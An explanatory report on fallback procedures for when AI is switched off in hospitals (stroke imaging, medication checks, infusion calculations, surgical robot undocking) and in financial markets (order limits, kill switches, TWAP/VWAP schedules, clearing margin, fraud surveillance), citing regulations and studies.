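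Radiologists also need to know that when the AI is off, an unmarked scan does not mean that the software found nothing. Even when the AI is running, a scan may be unmarked because the software could not process the images. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, approved in 2026, encourages manufacturers to show whether their software has processed or rejected each scan, and why. Marks the AI made before it was switched off can also remain on older scans. Some systems store these marks as a layer that the radiologist can hide, but others burn them into a copy of the image, so they still appear when a radiologist compares a new scan with an earlier one.

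The American college defines a qualified user of imaging AI as a licensed practitioner who can interpret the images without it. A department that follows this rule always has somebody qualified to take over, though the rule doesn't require a test of how well that person still reads images unaided. To protect this skill in trainees, the British draft recommends that they form their own opinion of a scan before they see the AI's.

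When AI has replaced a human reading, the department has to find another reader. In many breast screening programmes, two people read each mammogram, and a third person or a panel settles disagreements. If AI does one of the two readings, the programme must bring back a second person, accept single reading or let results run late. A clinic whose software screens for diabetic eye disease by itself can keep photographing patients' eyes and send the pictures to human graders elsewhere. People who attend screening usually have no symptoms, so a delay of a few days is normally safer than dropping a reading.

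### A suspected stroke by both routes

Suppose a woman arrives at a hospital with a drooping face and a weak arm. The emergency doctor orders a CT scan to look for bleeding and a CT angiogram, which uses dye to show the blood vessels. If a large artery in the brain is blocked, a specialist may be able to pull out the clot with a catheter threaded through an artery in the groin or wrist.

With AI, the scanner sends the images to the archive, which passes them to the AI platform. Within a few minutes the software detects a probable blockage, moves the scan to the top of the worklist and, in some hospitals, alerts the stroke team by phone. The team can start preparing the procedure room while a radiologist confirms the finding. The preferred approach in the British draft is for the AI to raise the scan's priority on the worklist so that a radiologist reads it urgently.

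Without AI, the emergency doctor calls a stroke alert before the scan, and a member of staff telephones the radiologist with the patient's name and the expected time. The radiographer marks the examination as urgent and phones again when the images are in the archive. The radiologist opens them ahead of all other work, looks for bleeding and a blocked artery, and telephones the stroke doctor with the result. The stroke doctor repeats it back, and the radiologist records the time and who took the call. The stroke doctor then calls the specialist.

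*Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites one group of patients for whom stroke AI cut the time from the angiogram to notifying the team by 22 minutes, and the time from arrival to the start of the catheter procedure by 23 minutes. The two savings are almost equal, which suggests that most of the benefit came from notifying the team sooner. If so, a hospital that has lost its stroke AI can recover much of the time by telephoning the team promptly.

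Telephone calls are a weaker replacement for AI when a scan shows something unexpected. The same review cites a hospital deployment in which AI cut the median time to detect bleeding in the brain from 512 minutes to 19. Momin and colleagues found an average saving of only 4.3 minutes for brain bleeds. The results probably differ so much because the scans were in different queues. A patient with an obvious stroke has a doctor chasing the result, but when scans are read in order of arrival, an outpatient scanned for headaches waits in line even if the scan shows a bleed. A department could reduce this risk by having one radiologist look briefly through all unread head scans every half hour.

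If the archive or network fails as well, radiologists can read new scans at the scanner's own console, take requests on paper and telephone the results, but they may have no earlier scans for comparison. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* (2026), a report on a radiology conference, says that Ellen Sun, an emergency radiologist in Boston, described radiology as particularly vulnerable to these failures because it is mainly digital. The AI platform would also stop receiving images, but that would be a minor part of the problem.

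### A drug order from prescription to pump

Like the interaction checks, most other automated checks on medicines follow written rules. The table shows a typical chain in a hospital, though products differ.

| Step | Rule-based check | What AI may add, and what replaces it | Replacement if the EHR or network fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribing | Looks up allergies, drug interactions and dose ranges in tables | Warning that an order is unusual for this patient; table checks and the doctor's own review remain | Paper prescription showing weight and allergies, reference book for interactions |
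| Pharmacist's check | Holds the order until a pharmacist approves it | Ranking of orders by risk; pharmacist works by urgency and arrival | Messenger takes a copy to the pharmacy, pharmacist signs it |
| Dispensing cabinet | Unlocks only approved drugs | Search for patterns that suggest theft; staff audit the logs and count stock | Nurse uses the override, pharmacist reviews it later |
| Barcode scan | Compares the wristband and the drug with the order | Usually nothing | Nurse compares the wristband and label with the paper chart |
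| Infusion pump | Compares the dose with limits stored in the pump | Suggested dose for some drugs; doctor uses a standard dosing chart | Nurse programs the pump by hand, stored limits still work |

If the AI alone stops, a nurse may not notice a difference. The cabinet still opens for approved drugs, and the barcode scanner still rejects the wrong drug. The hospital mainly loses an extra warning about orders that are unusual but break no rule, so it relies more on the pharmacist to catch them.

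An EHR failure removes several checks at once. A cabinet override lets a nurse take a drug from a limited list of urgent medicines before a pharmacist has approved the order. Hospitals normally restrict overrides to emergencies because they bypass the pharmacist's review, the only check by someone other than the prescriber and the nurse. In a long outage, staff may also need overrides for routine doses, so the plan should name the drugs to be added to the list and require the pharmacy to review each withdrawal.

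For high-risk drugs such as insulin, heparin and strong opioids, many hospitals require an independent double check. A second nurse reads the original order, does any calculation without seeing the first nurse's answer, and then compares the two answers. A colleague who is shown the answer and asked whether it looks right is much more likely to agree with a mistake.

Closed-loop dosing is rare in this chain, but many people with diabetes wear insulin pumps that adjust the dose using readings from a glucose sensor. If the automatic mode stops, the pump usually delivers insulin at a preset background rate, and the wearer works out the extra insulin for meals. Most of these pumps rely largely on conventional control formulas, so an order to switch off AI might or might not cover them.

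Outside hospitals, pharmacies in England receive most prescriptions through the Electronic Prescription Service (EPS). If EPS fails, Community Pharmacy England's *How to manage EPS technical failures* (2026) lists paper prescriptions printed by the doctor's surgery, emergency supplies at the prescriber's request, later collection or delivery, and referral to another pharmacy. A pharmacy that lost only an AI tool would not need these alternatives, because electronic prescriptions would still arrive.

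### An infusion rate by hand

Modern pumps calculate infusion rates themselves with ordinary arithmetic, so this task returns to nurses when the pump's drug library or its link to the EHR is unavailable, rather than when AI is switched off. The formula for a drug dosed by body weight is

rate (mL/h) = dose (µg/kg/min) × weight (kg) × 60 ÷ concentration (µg/mL)

The 60 converts minutes to hours. Suppose a doctor orders noradrenaline, which raises blood pressure, at 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute for a patient who weighs 80 kg. The bag contains 4 mg in 250 mL, and 4 mg is 4,000 micrograms, so the concentration is 4,000 ÷ 250 = 16 micrograms per mL. The nurse then works out

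- the dose per minute: 0.1 × 80 = 8 micrograms
- the dose per hour: 8 × 60 = 480 micrograms
- the pump rate: 480 ÷ 16 = 30 mL/h

A second nurse repeats the calculation using only the order and the label on the bag. Either nurse can also check the result by working backwards: 30 mL/h × 16 micrograms/mL = 480 micrograms an hour, or 8 micrograms a minute, which is 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute for an 80 kg patient. At this rate the bag lasts 250 mL ÷ 30 mL/h = 8.3 hours, so the nurse knows when to have the next one ready.

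The usual mistakes are wrong inputs. If the paper chart gives the weight as 176 pounds and the nurse enters 176 as kilograms, the rate comes out at 66 mL/h, more than twice the intended dose. If the pharmacy has sent a double-strength bag, 30 mL/h delivers 0.2 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The pump's stored limits would probably miss both errors, because the screen would still show a dose of 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The second nurse therefore has to check the weight and the label as well as the arithmetic.

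### What surgical robots do by themselves

*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker, Bederson and Rapoport, 2024) reviewed 49 robots that the US regulator cleared between 2015 and 2023, and classed 86% as only assisting a surgeon who stayed in control. AI mainly helps before and around the operation, by outlining organs on a scan or marking blood vessels on the camera image.

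If such guidance disappears during an operation, the robot still works. The surgeon can go back to the original scans, use ultrasound or X-rays in the operating theatre, and rely on visible anatomy. If the surgeon considers the operation unsafe without the guidance, there is time to pause it or change to another method. Losing the hospital network need not stop the robot either, because the console is usually in the same room and connected by cable, though the surgeon may lose access to the patient's scans.

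Some robots carry out a limited step by themselves. AquaBeam, for example, uses a water jet to remove prostate tissue along a boundary the surgeon has planned on an ultrasound image. The surgeon can stop the jet by releasing a foot pedal. A newer model uses AI to suggest the boundary. Without the suggestion, the surgeon draws it as before.

In July 2025 a team led from Johns Hopkins University reported in *SRT-H* that a research robot had clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight pig gallbladders, succeeding every time without a person taking control. The gallbladders were outside the body, where tissue doesn't bleed or move with breathing. Emergency procedures for patients still put a surgeon in charge. *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery* (Ryan, Shakir and Francis, 2026), published in October, reports agreement that in the most urgent cases bedside staff should wait for an instruction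 from the surgeon at the console before they start removing instruments. A hospital that used a more autonomous robot would have to decide beforehand who gives that instruction.

### Emergency undocking

Undocking means detaching the robot's arms from the patient and moving the machine away. It becomes urgent when the patient bleeds heavily, the patient's heart stops or the robot itself fails. *Perceived learning curve of the nursing team*, a study at a Brazilian university hospital, found that 7 of 25 participants had experienced an emergency undocking, mainly because of power failures or an unstable system. Losing an AI guidance tool would rarely require an emergency undocking.

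Ryan and colleagues surveyed 52 people from 10 countries, mostly surgeons and their first assistants, over four rounds. At least 80% of those who voted on each of 37 statements agreed with it. The statements distinguish a controlled emergency, in which the team has time to follow a sequence, from an uncontrolled one that threatens the patient's life immediately. For a controlled emergency, the research team arranged them roughly as follows:

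1. The surgeon announces the undocking and says which arms to remove. The others repeat this back and stop all non-essential work.
2. The surgeon stops operating. If one arm is holding back bleeding, the surgeon names it and it stays in place.
3. The bedside team straightens the other instruments, frees them from tissue and takes them out before detaching the arms.
4. The team controls the bleeding with a hand-held keyhole instrument or through an open incision, and only then removes the last arm.
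5. Circulating staff, who work outside the sterile area, drive the robot away while watching for obstacles.
6. The surgeon scrubs and joins the team at the table. Other staff have already prepared the instruments for open surgery.

In an uncontrolled emergency, the surgeon orders the instruments removed immediately and the team detaches the robot's arms as fast as it can. The anaesthetist leads the resuscitation. A suitably trained assistant may open the abdomen and pack it to slow the bleeding before the surgeon arrives, and the surgeon may use a quick antiseptic wash instead of a full scrub.

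*Standardising robotic system setup* points out that on some robots the cart will not drive away while any arm is still attached to a tube, even one already out of the patient. Staff may have to open a jammed instrument with a hexagonal key from the sterile set, and if the power fails they need the manual drive lever on the cart. Robots with each arm on its own cart need a different sequence from those with all the arms on one cart.

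After undocking, the surgeon either continues with keyhole surgery or makes an open incision. Keyhole surgery is possible when the patient is stable enough and the surgeon can do the operation with hand-held instruments, which often fit through the openings made for the robot. Several members of Ryan's panel said that in practice, teams usually go straight to open surgery when a robotic arm is holding back serious bleeding.

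Surgeons have not agreed on a target time for undocking a surgical robot in an emergency. In *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, a simulation study, teams undocked a da Vinci robot in about 21 seconds and another system in about 41 seconds. The average time to start chest compressions fell from 58 to 32 seconds over three rounds of practice, with no statistically significant difference between the two robots. For a planned trial, Ryan and colleagues assumed an average of 180 seconds from the announcement to full access to the patient. A hospital could time its own teams and set a target from the results.

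Practice helps mainly because people learn the order of the steps. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* reports that a series of 20 simulated conversions to open surgery cut the time needed by 55.2%. The researchers attributed 70% of the errors to the lack of a set order of tasks. Checklists and team briefings also helped teams complete the critical steps more consistently, according to *When seconds matter*.

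Assigning the roles beforehand is more contentious. The hospital protocol in *Development of a platform-specific objective assessment tool* makes the first assistant responsible for the instruments and arms, the scrub nurse for the open-surgery tray and the circulating nurse for the robot. The experts surveyed for that study did not agree that every preoperative briefing should assign such roles, possibly because emergencies are so rare. Ryan's panel also left part of the question unresolved. It included no scrub or circulating staff, although several of its statements prescribe their duties. The panel did not vote on the order of the steps, and nobody has tested the full sequence in a simulation or a real emergency. Only 28 of the 52 participants worked in a unit with a formal protocol.

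### National guidance on computer downtime

In the United States, the health department's office for health information technology (ONC) publishes the SAFER guides, which hospitals use to assess the safety of their EHRs. ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025) covers periods when staff cannot use all or part of the record. Its recommendations include:

- **Paper:** every patient care area keeps enough forms for at least eight hours, including forms for orders, medicines, laboratory tests and scans.
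- **Read-only copy:** the hospital updates a backup copy of the record at least hourly and tests it at least weekly. Staff can print from it, and any copy on a ward has emergency power.
- **Drills:** the hospital holds an unannounced downtime drill at least once a year and trains clinicians to order and chart on paper.
- **Re-entry:** afterwards, staff enter orders and similar information as coded data, scan the remaining papers, and match the temporary numbers given to new patients with their permanent records.

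The coded data matter because an EHR can't check a new prescription against a drug that exists only on a scanned page. An eight-hour supply of paper forms is enough for a short failure, but a hospital also needs a way to print more without its network. ONC recommends activating a remote backup site, if the hospital has one, within the first two hours of an unplanned outage. It also recommends notifying staff without relying on the failed computers, such as through a chain of mobile phone calls.

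None of the guide's 13 recommended practices mentions AI. ONC added AI to a separate guide on organisational responsibilities, according to its overview, *SAFER Guides* (2025). The Medicare programmes that include the guides in their measures still use the 2016 versions.

To detect an EHR that has become too slow, ONC suggests entering a test order for an imaginary patient every minute, all day, and timing how long the system takes to display it. A radiology department could test its AI the same way, by sending it a scan with a known bleed every hour and checking both the delay and the answer. This would catch a complete failure quickly and some kinds of silent degradation, but not a gradual loss of accuracy on unusual patients.

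Under NHS England's *business continuity management toolkit*, every provider of NHS care must have suitable continuity arrangements, including for services it obtains under contract. A named senior officer is responsible for these arrangements. On a plain reading, the requirement covers an AI service that a hospital rents.

The *eCARE 724AV Downtime Continuity Plan* (2019) describes how Milton Keynes University Hospital in England arranged its read-only copy. Staff use a dedicated computer that needs no login, and anyone who finds it switched off must turn it back on immediately. They print observations or fluid records only for patients who need them. *The next cybersecurity test is whether care can continue* (Josephson, 2026) warns that a backup can depend on the same failed identity service as the main system, a problem the hospital avoids by not requiring a login.

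AI-specific guidance covers monitoring in more detail than fallback. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI Deployment Fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024) includes planning for "safety contingencies" as one of the tasks in choosing a tool. The college's later guidance, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), sets out four steps: list the AI in use, decide what to monitor, collect the data, and act on problems by reporting them and working with the supplier. Since October 2024, UK regulations have required an inventory of software that helps interpret X-rays and similar images. A hospital could use the inventory to identify which tools a shutdown order covers, but none of the four steps sets out how to run the department once those tools are off.

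A hospital could fill this gap with a single page for each AI tool, listing who can switch it off, which settings to change, who takes over the work and how long they can keep it up. Josephson recommends asking the staff how long they can work by hand, because people who can cope for an hour may not manage for days.

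## Written procedures for trading and clearing without AI

Financial markets were electronic long before firms used AI, so a firm that loses its AI normally goes back to ordinary software. Matching engines follow fixed rules, central counterparties (CCPs) calculate margin with statistical formulas, and brokers have offered rule-based trading programs for decades. The New York Stock Exchange still has a trading floor, but when it closed the floor in March 2020 because of Covid-19, trading continued electronically.

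Entering every order by hand would be a much bigger change than losing AI. The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) describes professional trading without algorithms as an exception. The EU's rules on algorithmic trading apply to any program that sets the timing, price or quantity of an order, whether or not it has learned from data, so they cover both trading AI and most of the software that would replace it.

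### Limits on orders

In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders before sending them. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a broker to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, fall outside reasonable limits on price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The broker must keep the financial limits under its direct and exclusive control. These checks compare an order with preset numbers, so they work the same way whether the order came from an AI, an older program or a person.

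*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires similar limits on the price, value and size of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends to an exchange. If a firm accepts only orders within 5% of a $50 market price, for example, its system blocks a bid of $55. The regulation also limits how many times a strategy can repeat. When a strategy reaches that limit, the system disables it until a designated employee turns it back on.

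ESMA expects firms to set these limits as hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and recommends adding soft blocks that warn the trader earlier. It also expects firms to consider the risks of AI-generated trading signals when choosing the limits, according to *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, the law firm Macfarlanes' summary of the briefing.

Limits chosen for an AI may not suit whatever replaces it. Suppose an AI sends thousands of small orders, so the firm caps each order at 2,000 shares. If a human trader takes over and enters a single order for 20,000 shares, the cap will block it. The EU regulation lets a firm release a blocked order only temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after the risk department has verified it and a designated person has authorised it. A firm that expects to fall back on human traders would do better to agree a second set of limits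 beforehand.

Some brokers also apply the limits badly. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, reports in *Market Access Rule* that some firms set limits at unreasonable levels, left out certain types of order, or let an exchange choose the limits for them. FINRA does not say how common these failures are.

### Kill switches and lost connections

The EU regulation requires firms to have a kill switch that can cancel any or all of their open orders immediately, on every exchange they use. They must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, which lets them cancel an AI's orders and leave the rest in place. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that a single decision must be enough to withdraw all of a firm's orders or any subset of them, though the firm does not need a single button for this. Rule 15c3-5 does not mention a kill switch, although American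 exchanges and brokers commonly offer one.

Cancellations count toward the message limit, so the limit could interfere with the kill switch. A firm with 50,000 open orders should test whether its limit would slow a mass cancellation.

ESMA says that firms that rent their trading software should have contracts that let them suspend or end algorithmic trading without the supplier's consent or help. Such a clause lets a firm stop a malfunctioning AI, but it doesn't protect the firm if the supplier withdraws an AI the firm still wants to use.

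If a firm cannot cancel its own orders for technical reasons, it can ask the exchange to do it. The handbook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires trading venues to have a kill switch for this purpose. The exchange can also use it after suspending a member, or when the order book contains erroneous duplicate orders.

Many exchanges also offer cancel-on-disconnect. The firm's computer and the exchange regularly send each other short messages called heartbeats. If these stop for a set time, the exchange cancels the orders the firm sent through that connection. The service is often optional and may exclude orders meant to stay open for several days.

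Cancel-on-disconnect may not help when only the AI has stopped. The AI usually decides what to trade, while a separate program handles the connection to the exchange. If the AI stops but the connection program keeps running, the heartbeats continue, so the exchange does not cancel the orders. Orders at outdated prices then stay open for anyone to trade against. To prevent this, a firm can add its own timer that cancels the AI's orders if the AI has not responded for, say, two seconds.

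None of these controls reverses a completed trade. Knight Capital, an American broker whose faulty software sent millions of unintended orders in 2012, still had to unwind billions of dollars of unwanted positions after the orders stopped.

### From the stopped model to a safe position

The EU regulation requires each firm to have a continuity plan that covers the loss of systems, staff and outside suppliers, and to test it every year. The plan must include another way to manage open orders and positions, and the firm must be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading. The regulation leaves the order of the steps to the firm. After an AI trading model stops, a sensible sequence is:

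1. **Cancel.** The firm blocks new orders from the model, cancels the open ones and waits for the exchange to confirm each cancellation.
2. **Reconcile.** Staff compare the firm's record of its trades with those of the exchange and the clearing firm.
3. **Hedge.** Traders reduce the risk on positions that the firm cannot sell or buy back immediately.
4. **Resume.** The firm restarts the most urgent trading with a scheduled algorithm or human traders.

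The firm has to reconcile its positions with the exchange's records before hedging, because some orders trade before their cancellations arrive. The firm's record might show 40,000 shares when the exchange has already completed trades for another 3,000, and a hedge based on that record would leave those 3,000 shares uncovered. The firm also needs a record of its positions outside the AI system, or it may lose the record when the model is switched off.

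A hedge is a second position that gains when the first one loses. Suppose that when the AI is switched off, the firm holds $20 million of shares that usually move 1.1% for every 1% move in the market index. To hedge them, the firm sells $20 million × 1.1 = $22 million of index futures, which are contracts whose value follows the index. If each contract covers $250,000, the firm sells 88 of them. A trader can do this calculation in a spreadsheet. The futures protect against a fall in the whole market, but not against bad news about one of the companies.

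The fallback algorithm must be ready before the AI stops, because the EU regulation requires a firm to test a trading algorithm, and a designated person to authorise it, before the firm deploys or substantially updates it. Human traders can start sooner if they have working screens, permission to trade the relevant securities and suitable limits.

### Spreading a large order over the day

Fund managers often need to trade more shares than the market can absorb at once. AI can help by choosing when and how much to trade, to keep the order from moving the price. The rule-based alternative is a schedule. The simplest kind, TWAP (time-weighted average price), divides the order equally over time.

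Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 1,000,000 shares in one day. American exchanges are open from 9:30 am to 4 pm, which is 390 minutes or 78 five-minute intervals. The program therefore buys

1,000,000 ÷ 78 ≈ 12,821 shares

in each interval. Because of rounding, the last interval needs only 12,783.

If an AI has been handling the order and stops at 1 pm after buying 400,000 shares, the program has 36 intervals left to buy the other 600,000, so it buys about 16,667 in each. Keeping to the original schedule would leave about 138,000 shares unbought at the close.

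A related method, VWAP (volume-weighted average price), buys more when the market is usually busy. If 4% of a day's trading normally happens in the first five minutes and 0.8% in a quiet interval at lunchtime, a program buying a million shares buys 40,000 in the first interval and 8,000 in the second. The program needs only a table of past trading volumes.

Neither method adjusts to the market, so the fund keeps buying while the price rises, and other traders may recognise the pattern and buy ahead of it. The main loss from giving up AI is therefore a somewhat worse price. If the AI had saved 0.02% on this order, which is worth $50 million at $50 a share, the fund would pay an extra $10,000 without it.

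One person could enter 78 orders a day by hand, but the same schedule for a portfolio of 200 different shares requires 15,600, or 40 a minute. A firm that trades on this scale needs the simple program as its fallback, with people supervising it and handling a few difficult orders themselves.

The program needs limits on the whole order as well as on each slice. ESMA warns that checking only the slices could let through an order that is far too large in total. If someone types 10,000,000 shares instead of 1,000,000, each slice is only about 128,000 shares, which might pass a limit designed for single orders.

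### When many firms stop at once

A single firm can usually stop trading without much effect on the market, because other firms still offer to buy and sell. These offers come largely from market makers, which continuously quote a price at which they will buy a share and a slightly higher one at which they will sell it. If several large market makers relied on the same AI supplier, they could all withdraw their quotes in the same minute.

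The pension fund would pay more for its shares if most market makers left. In this example, sellers normally offer 5,000 shares at $50.01, another 5,000 at $50.02 and so on. An order for 12,821 shares then reaches $50.03, and the fund pays an average of about $50.018. If sellers offer only 1,000 shares at each price because most market makers have left, the same order reaches $50.13 and the average rises to about $50.069. The extra cost is about $650 for one slice, but other funds would be sending orders into the same thin market.

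Each firm's emergency plan could also make conditions worse for the others. If fifty firms follow the sequence above, they all try to sell index futures at about the same time, which pushes futures prices down. The firms that still quote prices may then see unusual losses and withdraw too, as many automated traders did during the flash crash of May 2010. The EU regulation requires each firm to shut down its algorithms without causing disorder, but a firm can only plan for its own orders and usually doesn't know which suppliers its competitors use.

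Market makers have a rule-based fallback, a simple program that can keep some quotes in the market. It starts from a recent price, adds a margin on either side and adjusts for the shares the firm already holds. Suppose the recent price is $50, the margin is 3 cents, and the program lowers both quotes by 1 cent for every 5,000 shares held. A firm holding 10,000 shares would then offer to buy at $49.95 and sell at $50.01. The firm would probably quote a wider margin and fewer shares than its AI did, because the simple program takes longer to detect that the price is out of date.

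### Trading halts

Exchanges halt trading automatically when prices move too far. In the United States, market-wide halts depend on how far the S&P 500 share index has fallen since the previous day's close. The middle column is based on a close of 7,000.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Index level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 6,510 | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless the fall comes at or after 3:25 pm |
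| 13% | 6,090 | Trading stops for another 15 minutes, with the same exception |
| 20% | 5,600 | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

Single-stock halts use a price band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most of the day, a large company's share can trade within 5% of that average, so a share that has averaged $50 can trade between $47.50 and $52.50. If the price reaches the edge of the band and does not move back within 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The bands are wider for smaller companies and for many shares near the close.

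Price moves trigger these halts, but the loss of AI alone does not. If market makers left but prices moved only slightly, trading would continue with wider gaps between buying and selling prices. In the example above, the thin market moved the price by 13 cents, or 0.26%, far less than a single-stock halt requires.

A halt gives firms time to cancel orders, check their positions and start their fallback programs. The exchange then usually reopens the share with an auction, collecting orders and finding the single price at which the most shares can trade. The auction follows fixed rules and does not require market makers to quote continuously. But if market makers still have no fallback when the auction ends, normal trading resumes in the same thin market.

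Exchanges rehearse market-wide halts with their members. A filing with the SEC describes yearly tests in which members confirm that they can process the halt messages and then send orders consistent with their usual trading. A firm that usually trades with AI could therefore pass the test even if it can't resume trading without AI.

### A trade on its way to settlement

Clearing begins once the exchange has matched two orders. Suppose a broker buys 10,000 shares from a market maker. In a step called novation, the central counterparty (CCP) replaces their contract with two new ones, so that it buys the shares from the market maker and sells them to the broker. If the market maker goes bankrupt, the CCP still owes the broker the shares. The CCP also offsets each member's purchases and sales, so a broker that bought 10,000 shares and sold 7,000 of the same stock receives only 3,000.

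The CCP then collects margin. Variation margin covers price changes that have already happened. If the share falls to $49, the broker's purchase has lost 10,000 × $1 = $10,000, and the CCP collects that amount. Initial margin covers the further loss the CCP might suffer while closing the position of a member that has defaulted. A simplified formula is

initial margin = z × σ × √h × V

where V is the value of the position, σ is the usual daily price change as a fraction, h is the number of days the CCP needs to close the position, and z sets the level of protection. For 99% protection under a normal distribution, z is 2.33. If the shares are worth $500,000, the usual daily change is 1.5% and the CCP needs two days, the margin is 2.33 × 0.015 × √2 × 500,000 ≈ $24,700. Many CCPs instead recalculate the position's value under hundreds of past price movements and take one of the worst results.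 Neither method needs AI.

At settlement, a firm must have enough cash available when each payment is due. The TRADE's *Traders are turning to AI to manage market impact on large orders* reports that ESMA found institutional investors using AI to allocate liquidity (the cash and securities on hand) during settlement.

The table shows the main fallbacks at each step. Details vary between CCPs.

| Step | What AI may add | What remains without AI | If computers or data links also fail |
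|---|---|---|---|
| Recording and novation | Search for unusual or mismatched trades | Matching by trade number, price and quantity | Manual trade files |
| Margin | Forecast of the next margin call, check for odd results | The standard margin formula | Previous day's margin |
| Settlement | Forecast of incoming cash, order of payments | Payment by deadline and size, larger cash reserve | Extended deadlines, or settlement on a later day |

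A bank might have $50 million in cash, owe payments of $30 million and $40 million, and expect to receive $45 million during the day. It can make the smaller payment first and the larger one after the incoming money arrives. AI can estimate when that money will arrive. Without the estimate, the bank can keep another $20 million ready so that it can make both payments on time.

The procedures in the table's last column are for computer failures, and a CCP that had lost only AI would rarely need them. With a manual trade file, the exchange or a clearing member uses another secure route to send the CCP a spreadsheet or data file listing each trade's number, price, quantity and parties. CCP staff load the file, look for duplicates and compare the buyers' total with the sellers'. If the normal link starts working again partway through, the CCP can use the trade numbers to avoid recording the same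 trade twice.

When a CCP cannot calculate new margin, it can apply the previous day's margin rates to today's positions. If it cannot see today's positions either, it can keep the previous day's total for each member and add a safety amount. Either method is reasonable on a quiet day. But in the example above, if the usual daily price change has risen from 1.5% to 2.5%, the correct initial margin is about $41,200, and the old rate leaves the CCP about $16,500 short. A CCP is most likely to be short of margin when prices are moving sharply, so it may need to ask members for more cash before its system is working again.

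Extending a deadline gives staff time to finish by hand, but several organisations have to agree to it. If a CCP sends its margin calls two hours late, members can pay only if their banks and the payment system stay open. The CCP therefore has to call the payment system's operator well before closing time and tell all its members the new deadline. If there still isn't enough time, the remaining trades settle on a later day, and the CCP holds margin against them until then.

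### How quickly exchanges and clearing houses must recover

Under international principles for market infrastructures, including CCPs and payment systems, critical computer systems should resume within two hours of a disruption, and settlement should finish by the end of the day even in extreme circumstances. A committee for payment systems and one for securities regulators wrote the principles together. CPMI-IOSCO's *Implementation monitoring of PFMI* (2021) checked how well 38 organisations in 29 jurisdictions followed them.

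Almost all of the 38 organisations said their plans met the two-hour aim, though a few were working to three or four hours and did not intend to change. The reviewers doubted many of the other answers and called timely recovery a serious issue of concern. A small number of organisations had no alternative way to process urgent transactions, and some of the others relied entirely on manual and paper methods. A few had tools for recovering critical processes by hand but said volume limited their use. Only five of the 38 were CCPs, and they answered before the pandemic, so the survey is weak evidence of how CCPs use AI now.

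All 38 had a second site, but most used the same arrangements there as at the first. Like a grid operator's backup control centre, a second site does not help if both sites run the same AI and its supplier withdraws it. The survey found a few organisations that kept different software, or an earlier version of the same software, at the second site. This is better preparation for losing AI, as long as the older version does not depend on the same supplier.

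eCFR's *Regulation SCI* (2014), the online text of the SEC's rules for the systems of exchanges, clearing houses and some other trading venues, has similar aims. After a wide-scale disruption, plans must be designed to restore critical systems within two hours and trading by the next business day. Critical systems include those for clearing and settlement, trading halts, market data, and opening and closing auctions. At least once a year, exchanges and clearing houses must test their plans with the members they consider necessary for a fair and orderly market, and they must coordinate these tests across the industry.

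The regulation also covers systems that another company runs on an exchange's behalf, so an exchange cannot avoid it by renting an AI. Its definition of a disruption includes an event that "significantly degrades" a system's normal operation, which could cover silent degradation of an AI. Unless the effects are trivial, an exchange must notify the SEC immediately once responsible staff have reasonable grounds to conclude that such an event has occurred, but staff would first have to notice the decline.

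Restarting within two hours may also be too soon. The same international committees advise organisations hit by a cyberattack to weigh settling on time against the risk of spreading the damage, according to National Law Review. The same judgement is needed after an AI has altered records. If a faulty program has assigned trades to the wrong accounts, a CCP that restarts before correcting the records will collect margin from the wrong members.

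### Fraud and market surveillance

Banks screen payments for fraud and money laundering, and trading firms and exchanges watch for market manipulation. The fallback for AI in all of these tasks is a rules engine that flags suspicious cases for people to review.

A fraud rule might hold any payment above $5,000 made from a device the customer has not used before to a recipient added that day. Reviewers then telephone the customer or check earlier payments. They should start with payments that are about to leave the bank, because stolen money is hard to recover once it has left. Money-laundering checks are less urgent. American banks, for example, generally have 30 days to report a suspicious transaction after detecting it.

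Most banks have a written fallback procedure. Galletti and Goldman's *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly?* questions whether banks have the staff and skills to use it at scale, because they have cut back manual and rules-based processes as AI took over the initial sorting of cases. It gives the example of HSBC, which uses AI to analyse hundreds of millions of transactions a month. If a rules engine flagged 0.1% of every 100 million transactions, reviewers would receive 100,000 cases.

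A bank can shorten the queue by raising the rule's threshold from $5,000 to $10,000, but it will then miss more small frauds. It can also delay risky payments or lower customers' daily limits until the reviewers catch up. These measures inconvenience honest customers, so the bank should decide in advance who can order them and for how long.

Market surveillance can use rules too. In spoofing, a trader places large orders without intending to complete them, to make others think demand is rising or falling. A rule might flag anyone who places a buy order five times their usual size, cancels it within two seconds and sells in the meantime. A model trained on past cases may also recognise variations that don't fit the rule, such as several accounts working together. Without the model, reviewers could look for these variations in a random sample of unflagged trading.

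The EU regulation requires trading firms to have an automated surveillance system, but the system does not have to use AI. Alerts must be ready by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of the next trading day if part of the process is manual. A firm that loses its AI in the afternoon therefore has some time to run the day's orders through a rules engine.

Firms' surveillance may not be good enough to begin with. Global Trading's *FCA flags gaps in algo governance, testing and surveillance* reports that the FCA reviewed ten firms that trade with their own money and found material weaknesses in how they tested algorithms and monitored for market abuse, though many had strengthened their governance since 2018.

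Banks and trading firms can later detect some of what they missed if they keep complete records while the AI is off. Once they have a working system, they can run it over the stored transactions and send the new alerts to reviewers. This may still reveal money laundering or market manipulation in time to report it, but it comes too late to stop a fraudulent payment.

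## What laws and standards require when AI is switched off

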